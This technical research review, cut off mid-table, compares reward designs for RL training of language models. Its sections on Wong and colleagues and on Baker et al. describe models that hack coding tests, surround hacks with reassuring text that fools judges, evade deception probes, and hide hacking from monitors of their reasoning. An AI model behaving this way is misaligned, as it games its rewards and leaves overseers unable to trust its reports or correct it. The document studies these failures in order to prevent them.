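The second has a simpler explanation. GRPO compares answers only with others to the same problem, and $p$ differs from problem to problem. On a problem the model never solves, an honest attempt earns 0.2 under the 90% monitor, while a hack earns 0.8. The model can therefore learn to hack the hardest problems even when honest attempts earn more reward overall. Raising the penalty from 3.0 to 4.0 would reverse this, because a hack would then earn −0.1 and an honest failure 0.1.

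This also suggests that easier problems help because a hack gains little over the rest of its group when most of the group already passes. Without a monitor, 60% of runs ended in hacking when the model started out solving 49% of its problems, compared with all runs when it started out solving 20%. Training for twice as long barely changed the result.

The judges Qwen3 235B and GLM 5.1 look almost identical in the table, but models trained against GLM solved 19.4% of test problems afterwards, compared with only 12.7% for those trained against Qwen. Models learned to surround their hacks with reassuring text. A section explaining the code appeared after 29% of hacks in runs with the Qwen judge, compared with 5% in runs without a monitor. In the first three of those Qwen runs, the judge's accuracy fell by 43%. The accuracy of three other judges, not used in training, fell by 30–34% on the same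 runs.

### How far the comparison isolates smoothness

Monitor reward dominance measures the size of a penalty, not its slope. If a monitor subtracted 3.0 from every answer's reward, dominance would be very high, but the penalty would have no effect because GRPO subtracts the group's mean. The correlations also combine runs that differ in the shape of the penalty, its weight and how often it applies. Doubling the weight raises dominance without making the penalty smoother, and lowering the threshold raises dominance by flagging more answers.

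Even the direct comparison between a graded and a thresholded penalty changes the penalty's average size as well as its shape, because a graded penalty usually has a different average. It penalizes almost every answer, including the many that fall below the cut-off. A cleaner test would choose the weights so that the average difference in penalty between hacks and honest answers was the same under both designs, and only the shape varied. Wong and colleagues did not match the penalties in this way. Screening is even further from a pure test of smoothness, because it removes the negative examples.

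The group did run a simpler comparison between all-or-nothing and partial-credit rewards for correct code. With partial credit, hacking started slightly later, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the final hacking rates were about the same. In two runs with partial credit, one of them in a version of the task without the loophole, answers grew until they hit the length limit. Making the task reward smoother therefore did little to prevent hacking, but the comparison did not directly test a smoother penalty.

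The meaning of drift is also in dispute. A researcher from another team ran follow-up experiments on the coding task and argued that models come to represent hacking as less deceptive simply because training reinforces it. When the model was trained without a probe, scores for a fixed set of hacks still fell by 0.17 at the layer the probe reads. Fine-tuning the original model on hacks from a run that had evaded a probe lowered the scores by 0.27, about as much as training against the probe had.

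If this is right, some of the drift that seems to come from a monitor's signal is a side effect of hacking. Hacking can't explain all of it, because the run with the loosest threshold drifted without any hacks to learn from, and the screening runs that hacked did not drift.

The experiment gives good evidence that weak and infrequent penalties fail, and some evidence that strong graded penalties can make a model stop doing the task. It gives much weaker evidence that a graded penalty causes more evasion than a thresholded penalty of equal strength.

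### What changed since the first benchmark

The group's first benchmark, published in December 2025, had more encouraging results. It used the same coding task with three runs per condition, each half as long, and had no graded penalty. A probe-based penalty prevented hacking in all three runs. Screening with true labels left hacking at 0.9%, though hacking rose slowly towards the end of some runs.

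At the later study's 40% failure rate, three runs would all succeed about one time in five, so the earlier result could easily have been luck. The earlier runs were also shorter, so the habit of replacing the tests had less time to spread.

Another difference is that the 2025 probe learned from hacks in the coding task itself, while the later study's standard probe learned from general examples of deception. The 2025 probe did better than a simulated monitor with 90% accuracy, although it was right only about 80% of the time during training. Perhaps it also flagged attempts that tend to lead to hacks. If so, systematic errors can be better than random ones when they fall on such attempts.

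In the later study, a new probe trained on hacks from three earlier runs again suppressed hacking. Repeating those three runs with the probe as a penalty produced no drift. In seven runs with other seeds, drift averaged −0.32, so the probe was getting worse at detecting hacks even while the outputs stayed free of them. It is rarely practical for a developer to complete a training run just to build a probe for repeating it.

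Across all monitors in the 2025 benchmark, hacking rose above 20% in four screening runs and only one penalty run. Screening preserved slightly more coding ability (2.3 percentage points at equal accuracy). In one failed run, the probe eventually screened out more than half the answers, and the hacks it missed then made up most of the answers left for training.

The claims have become more modest with each round of testing. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* (2026), an intermediate version with two environments, reported that its best methods matched the performance of models trained without a loophole, with no significant increase in hacking. In a version for the machine-learning conference ICML, Wong and colleagues reported that better designs cut hacking from 70–100% to zero. The November paper reports only that some designs reduced it to its level before training,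 and adds that no method fully prevented hacking without reducing performance.

### Medical answers and biographies

The group used medical and biography tasks to test whether the lessons from coding carry over. It lowered the thresholds, replaced some hard problems with easier ones, used a stronger judge, and switched the probes from penalties to screening.

| Task and monitor | Change in hacking with the ordinary design | Change with the improved design |
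|---|---|---|
| Medical, probe | none | −22.4 points |
| Medical, judge | some reduction | −23.2 points |
| Biography, probe | none | −9 points |
| Biography, judge | none | −86.2 points |

In the medical task, both improved designs brought hacking down to the rate of a model trained without the loophole. Compared with training without a monitor, performance fell by only 1.2 points with the probe and did not fall with the judge. On the validation data, the improved probe caught 75% of hacks but also flagged 48% of acceptable answers, compared with 18% and 10% at the original threshold. Discarding nearly half of the acceptable answers did little harm here because screening only shrinks the batch, whereas a penalty would have taught the model to avoid those answers.

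The biography probe failed for a different reason. Its recall fell from 68% on known examples to about 30% on hacks that appeared during training. Switching it to screening made hacking slightly worse, so that part of the advice did not carry over. The judge worked much better, but it needed both the lower threshold and the stronger model. Even then, only 32% of claims in the trained model's biographies were supported, compared with 49% for a model trained without the loophole.

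None of the improved designs used a graded penalty, so these results don't compare a graded penalty with a threshold. They are good evidence for high recall, and they show that screening can work with a very imprecise probe.

### Penalizing written reasoning

The worry that penalties teach concealment became prominent with earlier work on models that reason in writing before they answer. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (March 2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues used one language model to check another's reasoning for reward hacking in coding tasks. Reading the reasoning could catch far more hacking than reading the actions and outputs alone, and GPT-4o could monitor the stronger o3-mini. But when a monitor's verdict on the reasoning became a penalty in training, a model could keep hacking and stop revealing it in its reasoning. One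 response is to base the reward only on outputs, but later work cited by Wong and colleagues suggests that penalties on outputs may also obscure the reasoning.

Reasoning may become harder to monitor even without a penalty. Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, trained three models on rewards that depended only on the output and contradicted the instructions. Training used no monitor. One task set a word limit but rewarded answers that exceeded it. Another rewarded code that passed some tests but failed at least one. By the end of training, the models hacked in 87% of answers on average, but a monitor that read their reasoning flagged only 18% of the hacks. In the word-limit task, models wrote up to three times the permitted length, even though their reasoning was mostly about staying within it.

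An experiment that penalizes reasoning and then finds it uninformative needs a comparison run with the same faulty reward and no penalty. Without that run, researchers can't tell how much of the loss of information came from the monitor.

Yan and Hewitt's rewards also differed in shape. The word-limit and coding tasks had pass-or-fail rewards, while a third task had a continuous reward for favouring one company's answers over another's. The model's reasoning was least revealing in the third task, but the tasks differed in so many other ways that the shape of the reward may not have mattered.

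Researchers could recover much of the lost information without penalizing anything. They showed a language model answers from different stages of training, along with their rewards, and had it guess what was being rewarded. They then put that guess in the prompt during training. On tasks where models had learned to hack, this improved detection by 24 or 42 percentage points on average, depending on the measure, and some models began to state openly that they needed to write buggy code.

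## Continuous and discrete scores from learned judges

In the coding experiments, most of the reward came from running tests, and the monitor only subtracted from it. Many tasks have no such tests, so a learned judge often supplies the whole reward, and the model is trained on the judge's mistakes too. Developers can train on the judge's continuous score or convert it into a few levels, most simply by setting a pass mark.

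### The best policy under each reward

Suppose training maximizes the average reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from a reference model $\pi_0$. The best policy multiplies each answer's original probability by an exponential of its reward:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

To check this, solve the formula for $r(y)$ and substitute the result into the objective, which becomes

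$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \beta \log Z - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*).$$

The first term on the right is the same for every policy, and the divergence in the second is zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$. The odds between two answers $a$ and $b$ are then

$$\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)} = \frac{\pi_0(a)}{\pi_0(b)}\, e^{(r(a) - r(b))/\beta}.$$

Under a pass mark, two passing answers have the same reward, so the exponential equals 1 and their relative odds match those in the reference model. Dymetman's toy example followed this pattern. A continuous score still shifts the odds towards the higher scorer, even when both answers are good.

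In this example, a model gives three kinds of answer. Before optimization, bad answers have a probability of 0.30 and a score of 0, and good answers have a probability of 0.69 and a score of 1. Hacks, which exploit a flaw in the judge, have a probability of 0.01 and a score of 2. Any answer that scores above the pass mark of 0.5 earns a reward of 1. The table shows how common hacks become under the best policy.

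| $\beta$ | Hacks, continuous score | Hacks, pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3% | 1.2% |
| 0.5 | 9.2% | 1.4% |
| 0.2 | 68% | 1.4% |
| 0.1 | 99.7% | 1.4% |

At $\beta = 0.2$, the score multiplies the weight of good answers by $e^5 \approx 148$ and the weight of hacks by $e^{10} \approx 22{,}000$. As $\beta$ falls, good answers at first become more common, but below about 0.29 they are rarer than before training. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) illustrates the same reversal with four states of different value. Weak optimization makes the two best states more likely, but strong optimization makes only the best one more likely.

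Comparing the two rewards at the same $\beta$ slightly overstates how much more hacking occurs under the score, because the pass mark moves the policy much less. At $\beta = 0.2$, the KL divergence from the reference model is 2.6 under the score and 0.34 under the pass mark. Raising $\beta$ to about 0.47 for the score makes the two divergences equal, and hacks then make up about 10% of that policy's answers, still seven times as many as under the pass mark.

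The pass mark behaves much like a quantilizer, an agent design that Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016. Instead of choosing the highest-scoring action, a quantilizer samples from the top fraction $q$ of a base distribution. In the closed form given in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), each action above the threshold has its base probability divided by $q$. If $h(y) \ge 0$ is the harm that an answer does, the expected harm is therefore

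$$\sum_{y \text{ in top } q} \frac{\pi_0(y)}{q}\, h(y) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_0}[h(y)].$$

The same bound holds for the best policy under a pass mark, with $q$ as the share of the reference model's answers that pass. No answer's probability can rise by more than a factor of $1/q$, whatever the value of $\beta$. In the example, $q$ is 0.70, so hacks can make up at most $0.01/0.70 = 1.43\%$ of answers. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to taking a random apple from a large heap that contains one rotten apple. The apple is very likely safe even if nobody has inspected it, whereas a hard search for the best-looking apple might turn up only bad ones.

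A quantilizer adjusts its threshold to keep $q$ fixed, whereas with a fixed pass mark $q$ depends on the task. If good answers to a hard prompt have a probability of 0.001 instead of 0.69, and hacks still have 0.01, then about 91% of the answers that pass are hacks. The bound still holds, but it allows exactly that much harm. This may partly explain why Wong and colleagues saw less hacking when they trained on easier problems.

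*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) is an earlier study of the damage from optimizing against a continuous score. It used a large reward model in place of human judges, trained smaller reward models on the large model's labels, and optimized policies against the smaller models. The smaller models' scores kept rising, but the large model's score rose at first and then fell, as one would expect if the answers a small model scored highest were mostly ones it had overrated.

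### Different scores for equally good answers

The hack in the example was a rare and extreme error. Reward models also constantly make small errors by giving different scores to equally good answers. *Discretizing Reward Models* (Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls this oversensitivity and argues that standard benchmarks mostly overlook it, because a typical test item has one answer that is better than the rest. The top models agree with the human labels on 94% of items in RewardBench, a popular benchmark, and 84% in its successor.

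They replace accuracy with two measures. Let $u$ be an answer's true quality, which comes in whole-number levels, let $r$ be the reward model's score, and let $\epsilon$ be a tolerance below which a gap in scores counts as a tie. Discriminative ability is the chance that a better answer scores clearly higher, and specificity is the chance that two equally good answers tie:

$$D(\epsilon) = P\big(r(a) > r(b) + \epsilon \mid u(a) > u(b)\big), \qquad \mathrm{Spec}(\epsilon) = P\big(|r(a) - r(b)| \le \epsilon \mid u(a) = u(b)\big).$$

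One example is the prompt "Name a winner at Wimbledon 2019", which has several right answers because the tournament has singles and doubles events. Skywork V1, a leading reward model, gave the singles champion Novak Djokovic −1.3 and the doubles champion Robert Farah −19.3. It gave Jack Sock, who did not win, −18.8. On six right answers and two wrong ones, with a tolerance of 3 points, the model's discriminative ability was 83% and its specificity was 25%.

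GRPO turns these gaps directly into training signal. Suppose a model gives four of the answers in one group. The table compares the advantages from Skywork's scores with those from a reward of 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones.

| Answer | Right? | Skywork V1 score | Advantage from the score | Advantage from true quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novak Djokovic | yes | −1.3 | +1.40 | +0.58 |
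| Hsieh Su-wei | yes | −8.2 | +0.49 | +0.58 |
| Robert Farah | yes | −19.3 | −0.98 | +0.58 |
| Jack Sock | no | −18.8 | −0.91 | −1.73 |

Training on the score discourages a right answer slightly more than the wrong one, and it reinforces Djokovic almost three times as strongly as Hsieh. If the same bias runs through many prompts, the model can learn it. Viswanathan and colleagues therefore object to the common advice that a reward model should spread its scores widely to give a strong signal. Spread helps when it separates good answers from bad ones, but among equally good answers it trains the model on irrelevant differences.

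A reward model can have this problem even if it never ranks a worse answer above a better one. In their simplest model, the score is

$$r = s\,u + d + \eta,$$

where $s$ is the gap between adjacent quality levels, $d$ is a constant, and the error $\eta$ is spread evenly between $-s/2$ and $s/2$. The errors are too small to reverse any ranking. Measuring $\epsilon$ in units of $s$, the two measures for adjacent levels are

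$$D(\epsilon) = 1 - \frac{\epsilon^2}{2}, \qquad \mathrm{Spec}(\epsilon) = \epsilon(2 - \epsilon).$$

With no tolerance, discriminative ability is perfect and specificity is zero. Raising the tolerance improves specificity but begins to treat real differences as ties. For the raw score, the average of the two is $\tfrac12 + \epsilon - \tfrac34\epsilon^2$, which has a maximum of $5/6$ at $\epsilon = 2/3$. If answers are simply good or bad, a threshold halfway between the two levels reaches 1 on both measures.

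The proof shows that a good threshold exists, but finding it requires knowing where good answers end and bad ones begin. A misplaced threshold is harmful in its own way. If it lies a distance $\delta$ from the average score of a quality level, again in units of $s$, the share of equally good pairs that it splits is

$$\max\left(0,\ \tfrac12 - 2\delta^2\right).$$

In the middle of a level it splits half of them, and the two halves receive rewards a full point apart.

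When errors follow a bell curve, neither the raw score nor any threshold ranks every pair of good and bad answers correctly. If the gap between good and bad answers is twice the standard deviation of the error, the raw score ranks 92% of pairs correctly and reverses 8%. A threshold at the midpoint ranks 71% correctly, reverses 2.5%, and ties the other 27%. The threshold loses a good deal of signal, but it removes about two-thirds of the reversals, which would have trained the model in the wrong direction. Viswanathan and colleagues prove that, at every tolerance smaller than the gap, the midpoint threshold has a higher average of the two measures than the raw score. This advantage can shrink to almost nothing when the reward model is nearly perfect.

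### Clustering by the judge's own uncertainty

Since nobody knows the true boundaries, Viswanathan and colleagues estimate which scores are too close to distinguish. They score each answer four times with dropout, which randomly switches off a small share of the reward model's internal values, here 2%. The variation between the four scores gives a rough standard deviation for the answer's score. If two answers have standard deviations $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ and scores a distance $g$ apart, the gap between them has a standard deviation of $v = \sqrt{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2}$. The chance that the two scores are really within a distance $\Delta$ of each other is then

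$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{g + \Delta}{v}\right) - \Phi\!\left(\frac{g - \Delta}{v}\right),$$

with $\Phi$ as the cumulative normal distribution again. The algorithm groups the answers so that every pair in a cluster has a probability above a chosen minimum, such as 0.8. It ranks the clusters by their average score and uses the rank as the reward. The number of levels can differ from prompt to prompt, and the method needs no retraining of the reward model.

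For Skywork V1, the team set $\Delta$ to 10. If the dropout variation is small, the four Wimbledon answers above form two clusters, with Djokovic and Hsieh in the upper one (advantage +1) and Farah and Sock in the lower one (advantage −1). Clustering removes the arbitrary preference for Djokovic over Hsieh, but it can't correct Farah's low advantage, because the reward model had placed that answer among the wrong ones.

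The team compared clustering with a much cruder method that passes every answer scoring above the median for its prompt. The table shows discriminative ability and then specificity, both in percent, on benchmark prompts with several right answers.

| Reward model | Raw score | Median threshold | Clustering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 99.2 / 42.4 | 67.6 / 60.4 | 97.4 / 52.5 |
| Skywork V2 | 98.1 / 45.2 | 67.3 / 60.1 | 96.0 / 50.4 |
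| GRM | 97.0 / 41.4 | 66.5 / 59.4 | 82.6 / 78.5 |
| ArmoRM | 93.3 / 35.4 | 65.7 / 58.7 | 85.4 / 56.0 |

When the two measures were averaged, clustering beat the raw score for all four reward models, and the median threshold did worse than the raw score for all four. A median threshold passes half the answers whatever their quality, so with eight answers it must fail at least two right ones if six are right, and pass at least three wrong ones if only one is right. Clustering did worse than the raw score on the benchmark's usual measure, which is whether every right answer outscores every wrong one. For Skywork V1, this was true on 99% of prompts with raw scores and 75% with clusters. For GRM, it was true on 83% with raw scores and 35% with clusters.

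To see how these differences affect training, the team built reward models with a known flaw. Most of the preference data rewarded following instructions precisely, and the other 10% or 20% rewarded hedging words such as "possibly" and "maybe". Models trained on the raw score improved at the task at first, then got worse as they hedged more. At the 20% setting, one model first answered a riddle with "I am a Casino possibly a nightclub or a bar" and later produced text with "possibly" scattered throughout. With clustered rewards, the answer to the same riddle settled on a casino.

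Clipping, which caps the most extreme fifth of the scores, worked well at the 10% setting but failed badly at the 20% setting. The team suggests that when the flaw carries more weight, the cap may remove the reward for the real task instead of the reward for hedging. Clipping also doesn't change scores between the caps, so a model can still gain from small, irrelevant differences in the middle of the scale.

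The largest test used ordinary reward models. The team trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 60,000 prompts with four reward models, two strengths of KL penalty and three random seeds, then evaluated it on three mathematics and instruction-following benchmarks. Clustering was better than the raw score by more than one standard deviation in 10 of the 24 comparisons, and was never worse by that margin. The table gives the average accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems on which the model scored 47.2% before this training.

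| Reward model | $\beta = 0.01$, raw | $\beta = 0.01$, clustered | $\beta = 0.05$, raw | $\beta = 0.05$, clustered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 48.0 | 49.6 | 51.9 | 52.6 |
| Skywork V2 | 50.1 | 47.8 | 51.6 | 33.4 |
| GRM | 39.5 | 45.9 | 48.5 | 49.0 |
| ArmoRM | 19.1 | 38.0 | 20.8 | 45.1 |

One standard deviation over three runs is a loose test of significance that can hide bad results as well as exaggerate good ones. The clustered score of 33.4 for Skywork V2 counts as no worse than 51.6 because one run collapsed, raising the standard deviation to 28. In that run, the model began answering the examples in the prompt instead of the question, which also happened in runs with raw scores. Still, none of the clear gaps favoured the raw score, as some should have if clustering made no difference.

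On MATH, clustering helped most where training on the raw score had done the most harm. With ArmoRM at the stronger KL penalty, clustering more than doubled accuracy compared with training on the raw score, but the model was still less accurate than before training. Clustering therefore seems to protect against a poor reward model more than it improves results from a good one.

Clustering increased training time by about 15%. Using twelve dropout samples instead of four made no difference on the benchmark, so the precision of the uncertainty estimate may matter less than the choice of $\Delta$. The team chose $\Delta$ and the minimum probability for each reward model using 13 handwritten prompts. They acknowledge that the theory assumes a score linear in true quality, with equally large errors at every level, and that all training runs used one base model and one algorithm. They also warn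 that discrete rewards may slow learning and so lower the best performance a model reaches.

### All-or-nothing rewards for factual answers

Invented facts are a useful test of the choice between continuous and discrete rewards because a long answer can be partly true. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai et al., 2025) compares two rewards for reducing invented facts. The continuous one, VeriScore, splits an answer into claims and returns the share that retrieved web pages support. The discrete one comes from a language model that reads the whole answer alongside the retrieved pages and returns 1 if it finds no contradiction and 0 otherwise. The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B. The last column is the win rate on AlpacaEval, an automated comparison of general chat quality.

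| Reward | False claims in long answers | Wrong short answers | Chat win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7% |
| Share of claims supported | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2% |
| No contradiction, yes or no | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9% |

Both rewards cut false claims in long answers by a similar amount, but the continuous one made the answers worse in other ways, because the model learned to raise its share of supported claims by adding true but irrelevant statements or making general claims that are trivially true. With the yes-or-no reward, the average biography fell from 30.0 claims to 13.6, while the number of correct claims barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6.

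The gap on short answers is harder to attribute to the shape of the reward. The yes-or-no version gives full reward for "I don't know", and the trained model gave that reply to 55% of the questions in one of the two short-answer tests. Its accuracy on the questions it attempted rose from 22% to 40%. This behavior is sensible, but it results from rewarding "I don't know" in full, which a continuous reward could also do.

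Further runs test the shape of the reward separately from the rest of its design. When the same language model returned a factuality rating from 0 to 10 instead of a yes or no, training exploited the judge's bias towards certain styles of answer. This is the closest to a direct comparison, and it favours the discrete reward. But when VeriScore was made discrete with a threshold of 0.5, chat quality still fell. Chen and colleagues conclude that the reward must be binary and also assess the answer as a whole. Applying a threshold to a flawed score does not remove its flaws, and a threshold of 0.5 also allows an answer to pass with many unsupported claims.

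### Partial credit in physics

Partial credit can be exploitable even when it doesn't come from a learned judge. *Physics-R1* (Yang, 2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on physics problems with two rewards that a program computes from fixed rules. One gives 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. The other adds as much as 0.45 for a properly formatted answer, recognizable units and valid fractions, subtracts 0.25 if the answer violates a conservation law, and caps the total at 1.

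The model writes 16 solutions to each problem, and their advantages are computed from their rewards as in GRPO. With the pass-or-fail reward, when a fraction $p$ of the solutions is correct, each correct solution has an advantage of $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ and each wrong one has $-\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$, so the reward does not rank the wrong solutions.

Because of the cap, the partial credit has no effect among correct solutions and can only separate wrong ones. Yang illustrates this with eight solutions to a problem whose answer is 19.6 newtons. The two rewards give these advantages:

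| Solution | Final answer | Reward with partial credit | Advantage with partial credit | Advantage, pass or fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct (four solutions) | 19.6 | 1.00 | +0.96 | +1 |
| Wrong, with units and fractions | 42.0 | 0.45 | −0.45 | −1 |
| Wrong, with fractions only | 42.0 | 0.30 | −0.83 | −1 |
| Wrong, with units only | 19.8 | 0.25 | −0.96 | −1 |
| No final answer | none | 0.00 | −1.59 | −1 |

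The near miss of 19.8 receives twice the penalty of a well-presented 42.0. Partial credit here creates a slope towards better formatting. In a group with no correct solution, formatting would determine the entire update.

Dividing by the standard deviation gives the advantages a variance of about 1 under any reward that varies within the group, so a pass-or-fail reward doesn't give them more variance than other such rewards, although Yang also argues that it maximizes their variance. In the example, about 9% of the variance under partial credit comes from ranking wrong solutions, whereas pass-or-fail only separates right solutions from wrong ones.

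After 60 training steps, the pass-or-fail model led the partial-credit model by 8.9, 6.4 and 4.9 percentage points on three open-ended benchmarks and trailed it by 0.7 on a fourth. On multiple-choice questions, the partial-credit model led by at most 0.6 points. The comparison used one random seed. On the benchmark with the largest gap, three pass-or-fail runs had a standard deviation of 6.4 points, so much of that gap could be due to chance. The second-largest lead, 6.4 points, is more convincing because it came on a new set of olympiad problems where the standard deviation was 1.7 points.

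By contrast, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025), in *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, varied the reward in 600 runs across five small custom environments and found 18.7% less hacking with dense rewards than with sparse ones. They call a reward dense if the agent receives it often, so a dense reward can be a series of yes-or-no verdicts and a sparse one can be a continuous score. A close match between the reward and the real objective had the largest effect, reducing hacking by 31.2%. Yang's partial credit matched the real objective poorly. Partial credit that matched it better might have done less harm, particularly if a designer capped it so that it could never outweigh a correct answer.

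### Yes-or-no judges that failed anyway

A discrete reward may only delay hacking. In *Echo-N1*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter model for empathetic conversation, where no program can check the answers. They fine-tuned a large reward model on pairs of replies and used it to estimate the probability that a new reply was better than a fixed reference reply. In one version the reward was that probability. In the other it was 1 if the new reply was more likely to be better and 0 otherwise. Hacking began later with the discrete reward. The paper shows this in training curves but doesn't quantify the delay or show how much it varies between runs.

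The team's explanation is that people can say which of two replies is better but don't think in calibrated probabilities, so the discrete reward is closer to what the labels contain. The exponential formula suggests another reason. Under the continuous reward, a reply that already beats the reference still scores higher if its probability rises from 0.90 to 0.99, and exaggerating whatever the reward model overvalues is an easy way to raise it. In these runs the reward model overvalued long replies, and training without a reference reply drove the length up to the maximum allowed. The discrete reward stops rewarding extra length once a reply is ahead. It still rewards adding enough length to get ahead, which may be why it delayed the problem without removing it.

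The same project had a clearer failure with a reward that was discrete from the start. A second judge decided whether a reply sounded human or machine-written, and the model earned a reward only for "human". When general-purpose language models served as the judge, the reward kept rising while the replies became strange. On a test set, those judges identified the writer correctly only 42–51% of the time, which is about chance. A pass from such a judge is therefore almost no evidence that a reply sounds human, and the quantilizer bound gives little assurance when most of what passes is not what the developer wanted.

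Zhang and colleagues then trained their own judge, which was right 91% of the time on the same test. This judge saw each reply without the conversation before it, and the model exploited it too, learning to sound natural while ignoring logical consistency. A second version that also read the conversation held up much better in training, although it was slightly less accurate on the test set and recognized only 31% of the strange replies collected earlier, compared with 91% for the first judge. Accuracy on known hacks was therefore a poor guide to which judge would hold up in training. Access to the conversation mattered more, and both judges gave the same yes-or-no output.

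With the yes-or-no reward for factual answers and a weak KL penalty, the model learned to give very short replies, which rarely contain a contradiction, and its chat quality fell. Raising $\beta$ from 0.001 to 0.003 prevented this. The exponential formula can't explain the difference, because with a reward of 1 for passing, both values are so small that the best policy is practically the same. In practice, training stops well short of the best policy, and the KL penalty affects which passing answers the model reaches along the way. Dymetman's argument that a weak penalty lets a model collapse onto a few valid answers fits this result better. A pass mark preserves the relative odds of passing answers only if training reaches the policy in the formula.

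## What goes wrong at the edge of a threshold

A threshold can remove small, misleading differences between a judge's scores, but it also causes problems. The most common one in training is that the optimizer often gets no signal.

### Groups that teach nothing

GRPO learns nothing from a group of answers that all receive the same reward. If each of $G$ answers passes a check with probability $p$, the chance of such a tie is

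$$p^G + (1-p)^G.$$

| Chance that an answer passes | Tied groups, 16 answers | Tied groups, 64 answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 98% | 94% |
| 1% | 85% | 53% |
| 10% | 19% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 0.003% | almost none |
| 99% | 85% | 53% |

By the same arithmetic, the penalty from a monitor that flags 1% of answers has no effect on the update in 85% of groups of 16. Ties also tend to become more common during training, because the problems a model masters move towards the bottom row while the ones it can't solve stay at the top.

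Ties in reward can make a working training run look broken. Verma describes a 32-billion-parameter model trained on competition mathematics with eight attempts per problem. About 70% of the steps had zero reward and zero loss, and Verma had drafted the decision to stop the run. But on the remaining steps the average reward was 0.48, and the model was learning steadily. Verma now recommends logging the share of groups with no variation in reward, because a flat reward curve can mean either that the model has learned all it can or that the reward no longer distinguishes between its answers.

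One remedy keeps the threshold and changes which groups enter the update. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DAPO*, trained Qwen2.5-32B on mathematics problems with a reward of 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. They kept sampling until every group in the batch contained both right and wrong answers. With this change, the model's score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics contest, rose from 42% to 50%. The method requires more sampling. At a pass rate of 1%, it would have to sample about seven groups of 16 answers to find a usable one. On the team's own data, training took about as long overall because the model needed fewer steps.

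GRPO already gives a lot of weight to rare correct answers to hard prompts. A single pass among 16 answers has an advantage of 3.9, while each failure has −0.26. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) increases the advantage of these rare passes further. This makes sense when the check is reliable. If a model can exploit the check, the rare passes on hard problems are the ones most likely to be hacks, and the method would reinforce those too.

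The other remedy is partial credit. Verma trained a small model to answer questions by searching, but its progress stalled when the reward depended only on whether the final answer matched the correct one. Verma switched to F1, which measures the word overlap between an answer and the correct one, so two imperfect answers could earn different rewards. This switch and two changes to the algorithm together restored the learning signal, but the model still answered from memory when it should have searched.

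To correct that, Verma added a bonus for using the retrieved text and penalties for excessive searching, repeated queries and malformed commands. The model could earn the bonus and avoid the penalties without answering correctly. By step 1,000 the training reward was steady at about 0.50, while the share of exactly correct answers had fallen from 26.8% to 19.9%. The repair was to multiply the extra terms by a quantity that depends on correctness:

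$$R = F_1 + F_1\,\sigma(F_1)\cdot(\text{extra terms}).$$

When $F_1$ is zero, the extras count for nothing, and when it is 1, they count for 73% of their value. Verma reports that this stopped the gaming, but warns that it brings back the original problem on tasks where almost every answer has an $F_1$ of zero. These are one person's runs on a small budget, so they are more useful as an example of the sequence of failures than as evidence of how common it is.

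Breaking a tie can also train the model on meaningless differences, as with the graded penalties that Wong and colleagues tested. Partial credit therefore helps only when the differences it adds reflect the real goal.

### A ramp in place of a length limit

Answer length is a useful test of smooth penalties because a model can lower the token count only by making the answer shorter.

Training runs usually cut off answers at a maximum length and punish them for being incomplete. *DAPO* points out that this can penalize sound reasoning just because it ran long. As a first fix, the team excluded these answers from the update. They then added a penalty that rises gradually:

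$$R_{\text{length}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{up to } 16{,}384 \text{ tokens} \\ \dfrac{16{,}384 - \text{length}}{4{,}096} & \text{from } 16{,}384 \text{ to } 20{,}480 \text{ tokens} \\ -1 & \text{beyond } 20{,}480 \text{ tokens.} \end{cases}$$

A correct answer of 18,432 tokens is halfway up the ramp and gets a reward of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. One more token lowers the reward by about 0.0002. Because the penalty never exceeds 1, and the rewards for right and wrong answers differ by 2 before the penalty, a long correct answer always gets a higher reward than a short wrong one.

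The team added its changes one at a time, and each row of the table includes all the changes above it.

| Training method | AIME 2024 score |
|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 30% |
| Exclude answers that were cut off | 36% |
| Allow larger increases for unlikely tokens | 38% |
| Add the length ramp | 41% |
| Weight every token equally | 42% |
| Replace tied groups | 50% |

Removing the hard penalty produced the six-point gain in the second row. The ramp added three more points after the hard penalty was gone, so the table doesn't compare a ramp directly with a cut-off. Three points is also only about one of the contest's 30 problems, although the team averaged its score over 32 attempts at each. The results are good evidence against punishing every answer that hits the limit, but weaker evidence for this particular ramp.

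### Settling just inside the line

If misbehaviour is useful to a model, it has a reason to stay just below the threshold instead of lowering its scores further.

The normal distribution used earlier to calculate the slope of a threshold also shows how close. Suppose that raising the mean score by 1 earns the model 1 extra point of task reward, and that every answer above the threshold loses $K$ points. The best mean is a distance $z\sigma$ below the threshold, at the point where the gain from moving closer equals the added risk:

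$$\frac{K}{\sigma}\,\varphi(z) = 1.$$

| Penalty $K$ | Spread of scores $\sigma$ | Best distance below the threshold | Answers still flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.22 | 1.3% |
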